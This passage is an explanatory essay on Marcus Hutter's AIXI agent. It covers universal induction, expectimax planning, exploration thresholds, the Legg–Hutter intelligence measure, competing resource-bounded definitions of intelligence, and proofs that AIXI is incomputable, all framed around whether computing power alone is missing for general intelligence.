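# Does AIXI show that only computing power is missing for general intelligence?

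## How AIXI combines universal induction with planning

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world, learns from experience, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Nobody can run AIXI as written, because its exact choices are incomputable. It serves as an ideal of learning and planning without limits on computation.

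AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory works out the best actions for an agent that already knows the odds of every outcome, as a backgammon player knows the odds of the dice. Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s, doesn't require knowing the odds, but it applies only where the predictor cannot influence what it predicts, as with the weather. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, aimed AIXI at problems that neither theory covers, such as poker and driving a car, where the odds are unknown and the agent's own moves change what happens next.

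### The loop of action, observation and reward

The agent takes turns with its environment, which is whatever receives the agent's actions and sends something back. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle. The cycles repeat until a last cycle, $m$.

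The history consists of all the actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and the agent's task is to follow the policy with the largest expected total reward over its remaining cycles. The number of those cycles is its horizon. A long horizon matters because good actions often bring rewards only much later. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that an agent with a horizon of one move would play very bad chess, even if its rewards tracked the number of pieces on the board.

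This setting assumes very little about the environment. Its responses may depend on the entire history, so the agent may never face the same situation twice. If the agent knew how its environment worked, and there were finitely many actions, observations and cycles, it could find the best policy by comparing all possible policies. Hutter regards that part as unremarkable. The problem becomes difficult when the agent does not know which environment it is in.

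### Programs as hypotheses

In AIXI, each hypothesis about the environment is a computer program that reads the agent's actions as input and writes observations and rewards as output. One such program outputs a reward of 1 in every cycle, whatever the agent does. Another contains a chess engine, replies to each move and gives a reward at the end of the game. A very long one might simulate a city street. The program can follow any computable rule, as long as its output in cycle $k$ depends only on the actions up to cycle $k$, since an environment cannot respond to actions the agent has not yet taken.

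Comparing programs requires a language to write them in. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine as input. Whoever sets up AIXI picks one universal machine, the reference machine $U$, as the programming language for all the hypotheses. The length of a program $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$.

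Length gives a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine:

$$K(x) := \min_p\,\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}$$

A string of one million ones has a low $K$, since a short program can print a 1 a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a $K$ close to a million, because nothing much shorter than the full list of results will reproduce it. The first million binary digits of π look just as irregular, yet a short program computes them, so their $K$ is low. (A different reference machine would give different figures, though for any two machines the gap never exceeds a fixed number of bits.)

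The agent also needs a starting probability for each of these programs. The probabilities can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many programs. AIXI uses the universal prior, which gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If a fair coin were tossed to choose each bit of the reference machine's input, $2^{-\ell}$ would be the chance that the first $\ell$ bits spell out that program. Programs have to mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another, and the weights of all programs then add up to at most 1.

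Universal induction comes from Ray Solomonoff. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he set the prior probability of a sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Hutter connects this prior with Epicurus's teaching that one should keep every explanation that fits the facts, since no program starts with a weight of zero. He also connects it with William of Ockham's preference for the simplest explanation, since the shortest programs get the most weight.

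For pure prediction, with no actions to choose, the prior is already enough. Let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that the machine's output begins with the string $x$ when its input is random:

$$\xi(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that anything may follow $x$. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. This is Solomonoff induction, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes as algorithmic information theory combined with the Bayesian framework.

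A short argument shows why it works. Suppose that the data are a computable sequence, such as the digits of π, and let $\xi_t$ be the probability that the method gave in advance to the symbol that then came at step $t$. Multiplying all the $\xi_t$ together gives the prior probability of the entire sequence. That product is at least $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence, because the shortest program for the sequence contributes that much by itself. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $(1-a)^2$ is never more than $-\tfrac12\ln a$ for numbers between 0 and 1, Hutter arrives at

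$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\xi_t)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln 2 \cdot K$$

The left side is a sum of squared errors over infinitely many predictions, and the right side is finite, so $\xi_t$ must approach 1. For a sequence with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the squared errors total at most about 347, however long the prediction goes on. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for data from a random source, where the complexity of the source's probability distribution replaces $K$. As Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning*, a single prior therefore does nearly as well as the right one would have, whichever computable prior that is.

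### Learning as deletion

An agent using Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales the results so that they total 1. When the hypotheses are deterministic programs, the second probability is always 1 or 0. It is 1 if the program, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards that the agent received, and 0 otherwise. Learning therefore consists of deleting the programs that contradict the history, while the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

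Suppose there are only three programs, with lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, which rescale to probabilities of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. If the agent then receives a reward that contradicts the 2-bit program, that program is ruled out, and rescaling the remaining weights raises the probability of the 3-bit program to 0.8 and that of the 5-bit program to 0.2. In AIXI, infinitely many programs remain at every stage, because any program can be padded with instructions that do nothing, but the arithmetic is the same.

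Deleting the programs that contradict observations also works in noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. For example, an environment's rewards might follow the tosses of a fair coin. No short program predicts the tosses, but a program that contains the right list of results does. For $n$ tosses there are $2^n$ programs that contain a list, one for each possible list, and each is $n$ bits longer than the part they share. Each toss contradicts half of the remaining programs, so the group loses half its weight, as Bayes' rule requires for a hypothesis that gave the result a probability of one half.

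### Planning with expectimax

The agent now has probabilities for the outcomes of its actions and must choose an action. The method goes back to the American mathematician Richard Bellman, who argued in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) that when decisions have uncertain outcomes, listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing the returns is virtually impossible, and also unnecessary. Whatever the first decision was, an optimal policy has to be optimal from every state it leads to, so one can start with the last decision and work backwards.

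Expectimax finds the action with the highest expected total reward by working backward through a tree, whose branches alternate between the agent's possible actions and the environment's possible responses. It starts at the last cycle. For each action, it averages the reward over the possible responses, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the action with the best average. That average becomes the value of the position. It then moves back a cycle, adds the reward for each response to the value of the position that follows, averages these totals, and again picks the best action. It repeats this until it reaches the present choice. Bellman's equations use the current state of a system, which Hutter replaces with the complete history, so AIXI doesn't need to assume that situations recur.

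With two cycles to go, and leaving out observations, the value of the best plan is

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{r_1}P(r_1|a_1)\Big[r_1+\max_{a_2}\sum_{r_2}P(r_2|r_1,a_1,a_2)\,r_2\Big]$$

*Intuitive Explanation of AIXI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows how to tidy this up. The second action cannot affect the first reward, so $r_1$ and its probability can move inside the later terms, and the two probabilities merge into one:

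$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{r_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{r_2}\,[r_1+r_2]\;P(r_1 r_2|a_1 a_2)$$

The "max" and "sum" operators must alternate in chronological order. Because the second "max" comes after the first "sum", the agent can choose its second action based on the first reward. If both maxima came first, the agent would have to commit to a fixed list of actions and could not use anything it learned along the way.

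### The AIXI equation

Putting the universal prior in place of the probability $P$, and letting the tree run from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$, gives AIXI:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out, which here means from the right.

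At the far right, $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the prior weight of a program $q$. The sum next to it includes only programs that meet the condition written under it. When the reference machine runs $q$ on a full sequence of actions, its output $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$ must equal a particular sequence of observations and rewards, $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$. The part of that sequence before cycle $k$ is the actual history, and the part from cycle $k$ onwards is one imagined future. A program that gets any past observation or reward wrong fails the condition, so refuted hypotheses are excluded without a separate step. The inner sum is thus the combined weight of all programs that fit both the actual history and this imagined future.

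The bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward the agent would collect along that future. It leaves out rewards before cycle $k$ because no action can change them now. Multiplying the bracket by the inner sum weights each future's total reward by how plausible that future is.

The sum $\sum_{o_m r_m}$ then adds these products over every observation and reward that could arrive in the last cycle, which gives the average. The $\max_{a_m}$ to its left keeps the value of the best last action. The dots stand for the same pair of operations in each earlier cycle, back to the present one. At the far left, "arg max" returns the action with the highest value, rather than the value itself, and AIXI takes this action as $a_k$. After the environment returns an observation and reward, the history is one cycle longer and AIXI repeats the whole calculation.

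A true average would also require dividing by the combined weight of all the programs that fit the history. This total weight is the same for every action the agent might take next, so leaving it out does not change the choice. Hutter stresses that the equation completely determines every action once the reference machine, the last cycle $m$, and the finite sets of possible actions, observations and rewards are fixed.

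### When AIXI explores

The earlier example can illustrate both halves of the equation. When only the 3-bit and 5-bit programs remain, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle under both programs, while going right gives 0 under the 3-bit program and 1 under the 5-bit program.

The agent learns nothing from going left, since both programs output the same reward. Going right once shows which program is true, because a reward of 0 rules out the 5-bit program and a reward of 1 rules out the 3-bit program. If two cycles remain and the agent starts with left, it gets 0.5 and still does not know which program is true. In the last cycle the expected reward is 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right, so it goes left again, for a total of 1. If it starts with right, then with probability 0.8 it gets 0, goes left and ends with 0.5. With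 probability 0.2 it gets 1, goes right again and ends with 2. The expected total from starting with right is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the agent starts with left.

For $m$ cycles, always going left earns $0.5m$. Trying right once and then doing what is best earns

$$0.8\times 0.5(m-1)+0.2\times m = 0.6m-0.4$$

| Cycles left | Always left | Right once, then the best action |
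|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

AIXI explores when $m$ exceeds 4. Any trial worth making should be made immediately, because each cycle of delay leaves less time to profit from a good result. The table also shows how much the order of "max" and "sum" matters. With ten cycles left, the best plan for an agent that had to fix all its moves in advance would be ten steps to the left, for a value of 5. AIXI's value is 0.6 higher entirely because it can react to what it observes.

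The threshold of 4 comes from the program lengths. Let the program under which right pays be $d$ bits longer than its rival, and let its probability be $p$. The gain from exploring, compared with always going left, is then

$$\tfrac12\,[\,p\,m-(1-p)\,]$$

which is positive when $m$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$. That ratio is the odds against the longer program, and under the universal prior the odds are exactly $2^d$. A difference of 2 bits gives 4 cycles, a difference of 10 bits gives 1,024, and with 20 bits the agent needs a horizon of more than a million cycles before one step to the right is worth its cost. Other payoffs only put a constant in front: if a fruitless trial costs $c$ and success gains $g$ per cycle, the threshold is $(c/g)\,2^d$.

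AIXI's equation has no term that rewards curiosity. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, including Hutter, presents this as AIXI's solution to a standard problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards: how to divide time between exploring and exploiting what one already knows. Many practical methods add a bonus for novelty. AIXI doesn't need one, and it stops exploring once it is sure enough of its environment. In the example, though, whether it starts exploring at all depends on the difference in length, in bits, between two programs.

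### Where the parts came from

Few of these components were new in 2000. Bellman's method dates from the early 1950s and Solomonoff's prior from the early 1960s. Kolmogorov complexity is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who proposed it in 1965, but Vitányi notes that it had already appeared as a by-product of Solomonoff's work on induction. Hutter extended the universal prior to take actions as input and used it in place of the true probabilities that decision theory had always required.

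Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* sets out the theory in full. In its abstract, he writes that most if not all AI problems fit into this framework, which "reduces the conceptual problems to pure computational ones". The 2024 textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* still calls AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. If the conceptual problems really are solved, the only remaining obstacle to a working general intelligence is the computation needed to evaluate AIXI's equation.

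## The argument that only computing power is missing

Hutter's claim that AIXI turns the conceptual problems of AI into computational ones amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. General intelligence is the ability to earn reward across computable environments.
2. AIXI has more of this ability than any other agent.
3. AIXI has a complete mathematical definition, with no gaps for later research to fill.
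4. Therefore, only computation separates today's machines from a generally intelligent agent.

Premise 2 follows almost directly from premise 1 once "ability to earn reward" has an exact meaning. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 1 and the step from a complete definition to the conclusion.

### Why a definition was an advance

Hutter argued in 2003 that unlimited computing power would not make AI easy without a definition of the problem. A machine with unlimited computation could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, and it could solve NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles and scheduling tasks, by trying every candidate solution. But it could not drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody had stated those problems precisely enough for a computer to start on them. Hutter offered AIXI as a way to state them.

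The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, although no computer can work through all the games to find it. If the proposal succeeds, AIXI's equation likewise determines the best action in driving for every history of camera images, steering movements and rewards. The only remaining task is to calculate or approximate that action.

In 2012, Hutter argued from history that making a vague concept precise has usually brought a large leap forward, citing examples such as sets, energy, temperature and infinity. Russell's paradox, a contradiction in the informal idea of a set, undermined the foundations of mathematics until mathematicians agreed on a fully formal theory of sets. AI had no such foundation, and its researchers had argued in circles about what intelligence was until most of them stopped discussing it.

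AIXI also differs from frameworks that leave part of the agent unspecified. Bayesian statistics, for example, supplies a rule for updating a prior but not the prior itself. AIXI specifies a prior, a learning rule and a planning rule. This completeness is useful even to critics, because mathematicians can prove theorems, including unfavourable ones, about an exactly defined agent but not about "intelligence" in the everyday sense.

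Hutter argues that simple rules often have complicated results. Repeating the step $z \to z^2+c$ produces endlessly detailed fractals, and the laws of quantum electrodynamics give rise to all of chemistry. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Marcus Hutter*, he claimed that one equation can describe intelligence too. AIXI's equation doesn't mention logical reasoning or creativity, but he expects them to emerge wherever they help the agent collect reward. The evidence for this is thin. In 2012 Hutter wrote that he had proved some of his claims about such abilities but that most still needed work, and that it would be very interesting to show that logic emerges.

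### What AIXI's supporters claim

Supporters of AIXI differ on how much it solves. In 2003 Hutter wrote that it "may overcome all (except computational) problems" of earlier reinforcement learning algorithms. One problem he had in mind was that those algorithms worked only in restricted environments, such as ones where the current state contains everything relevant to the future. They also had trouble balancing exploration against exploitation and learned more slowly than necessary, and some were prone to diverge instead of settling on an answer. By 2012 Hutter was calling AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but he put "solution" in quotation marks himself and added that AIXI was more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

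The computer scientist Bill Hibbard went further, calling Solomonoff induction, the half of AIXI that predicts, an algorithm for intelligence whose only fault is inefficiency. He described all AI theory as the study of how to predict and plan in this way efficiently. On his account, though, either better algorithms or faster machines could supply what is missing.

The researchers who built MC-AIXI, a working approximation of AIXI, were more cautious. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues, including Hutter, who proposed AIXI, wrote that it "is by no means an algorithmic solution" to the problem of learning to act in an unknown environment. They preferred to call it an optimality notion, meaning a standard for judging decisions.

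Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and his long-time collaborator Shane Legg, treat AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence that real systems can approach but never reach. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately translate into instructions for building a modern engine, and they acknowledge that the theory of AIXI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

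These statements are mostly about what an ideal agent would do. The claim that engineers now need only more computation is much stronger, and whether it is true depends on how much computation it allows.

### Three readings of the conclusion

On the most generous reading, the argument allows unlimited computation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hutter describes a procedure that would use it to find the program behind a set of data. The procedure runs all programs side by side, giving half of the computing time to the first, half of the remainder to the second, and so on, and compares each program's output with the data when that program halts. He says this works in principle. But AIXI's choices are incomputable, so "unlimited" needs a more exact meaning here. A machine that can run for any finite time is much weaker than an imaginary one that can complete infinitely many steps and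 then report the result.

A stricter reading allows only a finite amount of computation, but that amount may be more than the physical world could supply. Hutter's computable version of the agent, AIXItl, needs only finite computation because it restricts the length and running time of the policies it considers. Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits that apply even to finite computations: Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite region with finite energy can hold. If an agent needed more than these limits permit, computing power would be "all that is missing" only in a sense that ignores whether any physical computer could provide it.

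To matter for forecasts of AI, the claim that only computing power is missing has to mean that people could build the necessary hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by $4^{10}$, or about a million. For an agent that tries every program up to some maximum length, with a fixed running time for each, every extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. Since $4^{10}=2^{20}$, ten years of growth would let the agent try programs that are 20 bits longer, which is about two and a half characters of ordinary text.

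This calculation applies only to brute force, and better algorithms could change it completely. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have recently cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of three each year. But a better algorithm is a new idea about how to use computing power, so if closing the gap depends on better algorithms, computing power is not the only thing missing.

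### Intelligence as a weighted sum of rewards

The most exact form of premise 1 is a measure of intelligence by Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they collected and examined more than 70 existing definitions. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) took the common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

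The range of environments includes every computable one, even those that involve chance, as long as a computer can calculate the odds. Goals take the form of rewards, and no environment may pay out more than 1 in total. Let $V^\pi_\mu$ be the total reward that the policy $\pi$ can expect in the environment $\mu$. The intelligence of the policy, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

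Each environment contributes the reward that the policy expects there, weighted for simplicity as in the universal prior.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting by pointing out that ordinary intelligence tests reward a preference for simple explanations. A test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 and mark 10 as correct. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, and its fifth value is 58. The answer 10 is better only because its rule is simpler.

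The measure ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low because it cannot exploit any pattern. IBM's Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess. A basic learner that records which actions have brought reward after each observation scores higher than both, because it can exploit some of the structure in many environments. Its score generally rises further if it can also remember earlier steps and plan ahead.

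However, the weights are extremely uneven. A perfect result in an environment with a complexity of 200 bits adds at most $2^{-200}$ to the score. An improvement of 0.01 in a 10-bit environment adds about 0.00001, more than $10^{55}$ times as much. An agent could therefore become excellent at chess, or at most of what people do for a living, with hardly any effect on its score.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the related criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in the actual one. One could count only tasks of current or future human interest, but they note that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They add that a more specialised learner, such as a large neural network, may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, even if AIXI has seen the same training data. AIXI is certain to do better only as the set of tasks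 expands towards all computable ones. If "general intelligence" means competence at the tasks people care about, premise 1 needs a different measure, and premise 2 may then be false.

With the measure as it stands, premise 2 takes one line to prove. Expected reward is an average, so adding up the weighted rewards from separate environments gives the same total as the expected reward in a single mixed environment $\xi$, where the weights act as probabilities:

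$$\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises the right-hand side, so no other policy can score higher. This holds only if the agent and the measure use the same weights, and therefore the same reference machine. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues from this condition that AIXI's claim to the top score is subjective.

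The result is unsurprising because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. People who accept the measure for independent reasons need no further argument for premise 2, but AIXI's top score is not itself a reason to accept the measure.

### Definitions that include limited resources

The Legg–Hutter measure does not account for the time or memory an agent uses. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) objects that two agents with identical behaviour receive the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose its actions. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and he doubted that it would be intelligent. Legg and Hutter respond that they do not care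 whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table if it performs well across a wide enough range of environments.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), an intelligent system in Wang's sense is finite, so it lacks the time and storage to process everything. It also works in real time and is open, which means that nobody specified the content of its tasks before developing the system.

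AIXI meets part of this description. It starts with insufficient knowledge, because it does not know which environment it is in, and its designer does not have to specify its tasks. But it has unlimited memory, and its environment waits in every cycle until it finishes calculating, however long that takes. Because AIXI never has to decide what to ignore, what to forget or when to stop thinking, it falls outside Wang's definition of intelligence, rather than counting as a perfect or poor example of it.

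Wang appeals partly to how people use the word "intelligent", which they do not usually apply to solving a problem by considering every possibility, even when this works perfectly. AIXI uses this kind of method, weighing every program that fits its history and every future up to its horizon. Wang also wants a definition of intelligence to be fruitful, which for him includes guiding the design of a system. A definition that ignores resources does little to help a designer choose between two methods that would both eventually reach the right answer.

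Another efficiency-based definition comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* quotes his view that an intelligent agent should adapt to "unknown unknowns across an unknown range of tasks and domains". Suppose that two systems with the same built-in knowledge play chess equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after a billion. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

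Chollet's definition threatens the argument less than Wang's does, because it mainly concerns experience and built-in knowledge, and unlimited computation supplies neither. Unlimited experience would leave it nothing to measure, since a system could then acquire any skill by practice alone. AIXI might even do well by Chollet's standard. Genewein and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction as the most data-efficient method of prediction on average over all computable environments, although that average is little guide to its efficiency on any particular range of tasks.

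### Whether a definition can leave out cost

Legg and Hutter call the addition of resource limits in an earlier version of Wang's definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent faces them anyway and the definition does not have to mention them. If they are avoidable, for instance because someone discovers a vastly more powerful form of computation, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

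The rat is a good example against ranking agents by efficiency, but Wang instead treats scarce resources as a condition for intelligence. The imaginary supercomputers are a harder case for him, because he would have to say that a machine could lose its intelligence by gaining enough memory and speed. He could reply that a machine with no need to economise isn't using intelligence, even if its answers are excellent.

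Both sides judge a choice by what the agent had to work with when it made that choice, but they disagree about whether this includes the time it had to think. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adaptation in Wang's sense is about effort more than outcome, so an intelligent system can make the best use of what it has and still fail. (A reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role.) Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success in a single case. They describe a game in which a player receives a $10 note for saying "yes" and nothing for saying "no". After twelve rounds, an intelligent player says "yes" again and is shot, because the thirteenth round has a different rule. A dim player who says "no" survives, but only by luck.

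Another of Legg and Hutter's defences rests on the difference between a definition and a test. In one standard definition, an infinite sequence is random if it contains no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so practical tests check for a limited number. Defining randomness as passing those tests would still be a mistake, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, the definition of the shortest route through a set of cities need not mention how long that route takes to find.

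This is a good defence of premise 1 as a description of the goal, but it weakens the step to the conclusion. A definition that ignores computation contains no information about how to reduce the computation needed. The shortest route has always had an exact definition, but people still had to invent good methods for finding it. Legg and Hutter themselves say that a key goal of AI is to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. The four-step argument comes close to describing what is left to do if finding those algorithms is routine engineering, but if it takes discoveries as difficult as AIXI, the word "computation" in step 4 covers most of the unsolved problem.

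## How much computation AIXI and AIXItl require

Under the most generous reading of the argument, AIXI has unlimited computation. Even then, the inner sum of AIXI's equation covers all programs that fit the history, and no computer can work out in general which programs those are.

### Why the universal prior is incomputable

Testing a program against the history means running it, and the difficult programs are the ones that have not printed anything yet. After a billion steps, such a program might be about to print the right reward, or it might be stuck in a loop.

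Telling these cases apart is a form of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it for all programs. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will halt, then loops forever if the prediction is "halts" and halts if the prediction is "loops", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

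A computer can still approximate the universal prior from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds $2^{-\ell}$ to a running total whenever a program of $\ell$ bits prints the given string. The total never exceeds the true value, but nobody can tell how far below it the total is. Suppose programs with a combined weight of 0.3 have printed the history followed by a reward of 1, programs with a weight of 0.2 have printed it followed by a reward of 0, and programs with a weight of 0.1 are still running. The probability of a reward of 1 could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.67. Some of the remaining programs may run forever without printing anything, so waiting may never narrow the range.

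No cleverer method can get around this. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives a short proof. Suppose some program could calculate the universal prior's predictions. Another program could then use it to print a sequence of bits, each time choosing a bit to which the prior gave a probability of at most one half. Since a program prints this sequence, Solomonoff's error bound applies, and the probabilities the prior gives to the printed bits must approach one. But those probabilities never exceed one half, so the first program cannot exist.

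A similar argument shows that AIXI is incomputable whatever the reference machine. If a program could calculate AIXI's actions, another program could serve as an environment that gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, and the maximum reward in every later cycle once the agent does anything else. In this environment AIXI would receive no reward and would learn to expect none from continuing. But the true hypothesis about the environment would always fit the history, so it would keep at least its starting weight, and it predicts the maximum reward after any deviation. Deviating would eventually have the higher expected reward, so AIXI would have to act differently from AIXI, which is a contradiction.

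The same trap works against any agent that runs on a computer. Every approximation of AIXI, however large, has some computable environment in which it earns nothing while a single different action would have earned the maximum from then on. (That environment has to include the agent's own program, so for a complicated agent it normally carries very little weight in the Legg–Hutter measure.)

### How far AIXI is from being computable

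Some incomputable problems are harder than others. Logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy by how often a question switches between "there is" and "for every". Whether a program halts on a given input takes only one search, for a step at which it stops. Whether it halts on every input is harder, because there has to be such a step for every input, and no finite amount of testing settles the answer either way. Each level of the hierarchy corresponds to a computer with a stronger oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers every question of a certain difficulty. The first oracle answers the halting problem for ordinary programs.

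Limit computable problems come just above the computable ones. A program can make guesses about them that eventually settle on the right answer, but it gives no signal when they have. The halting problem is an example. A program can run another program, guess "never halts" while it is still running, and change the guess to "halts" if it stops. The final guess is always right, but a guess of "never halts" might still change. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) defines limit computability for numerical functions as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

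Limit computability is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach without an oracle. Leike and Hutter therefore require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), since otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research".

Ties between actions cause a problem for exact AIXI here. If two actions have different values, accurate enough estimates will eventually show which is better. If their values are exactly equal, the order of the estimates may keep changing forever, so the choice never settles. Either action would do, but confirming a tie is harder than comparing two unequal values. An ε-optimal agent avoids this problem because its policy only has to come within a small amount ε of the best possible value after every history. It can stop comparing actions once the remaining difference is too small to matter. Leike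 and Hutter note that ε can shrink towards zero over the agent's life.

Agents with no last cycle have a second problem. Some hypotheses eventually stop producing output, as if the world had ended, but Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the environment continues with no further reward. An agent that maximises expected reward should choose the first action, but an agent following the original definition chooses the second. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, which corrects the choice and makes the agent easier to approximate.

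| Agent | Exact best actions | Actions within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed last cycle | Incomputable, at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI with no last cycle, original definition | Not limit computable on some reference machines | Not limit computable on some reference machines |
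| AIXI with no last cycle, revised definition | Incomputable, at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

Leike and Hutter state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for the original infinite-horizon definition, on a reference machine constructed for the purpose. For the revised definition, they prove that exact AIXI is incomputable on every machine but leave open whether it is limit computable.

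The row for a fixed last cycle concerns a single program that would have to produce the best policy for any last cycle it was given. For one particular last cycle, say the millionth, the best policy is a finite lookup table of actions. Some program contains that table, so the policy is trivially computable, but this doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which lookup table is right.

As the first row shows, if an agent already knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never ends, a program can find actions arbitrarily close to optimal, although this planning takes a lot of computation. AIXI is incomputable because it learns by weighing every program that might explain the history.

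### What unlimited computation would achieve

The positive result supports the argument more than it may seem to. There is a program that, given any history, eventually settles on an action within ε of AIXI's best. Hutter's procedure of running all programs side by side to find the one that produced a set of data works in the same sense. It eventually finds the shortest such program, but it can never confirm that it has, because shorter candidates may still be running.

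But nobody can say how much time is enough. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which a nearly optimal agent would have to solve the halting problem. After seeing a code for the number $n$, the agent chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of ½ in every later cycle. The second gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if the $n$th program halts, and otherwise the environment eventually ends without giving any reward. This environment has so much weight that any agent within 1/9 of the best value must choose the second action exactly when the $n$th program halts. If one could compute a limit on how long the agent's guesses take to settle, one could wait that long, read off the action and solve the halting problem. So on this machine the waiting time grows faster than any computable function.

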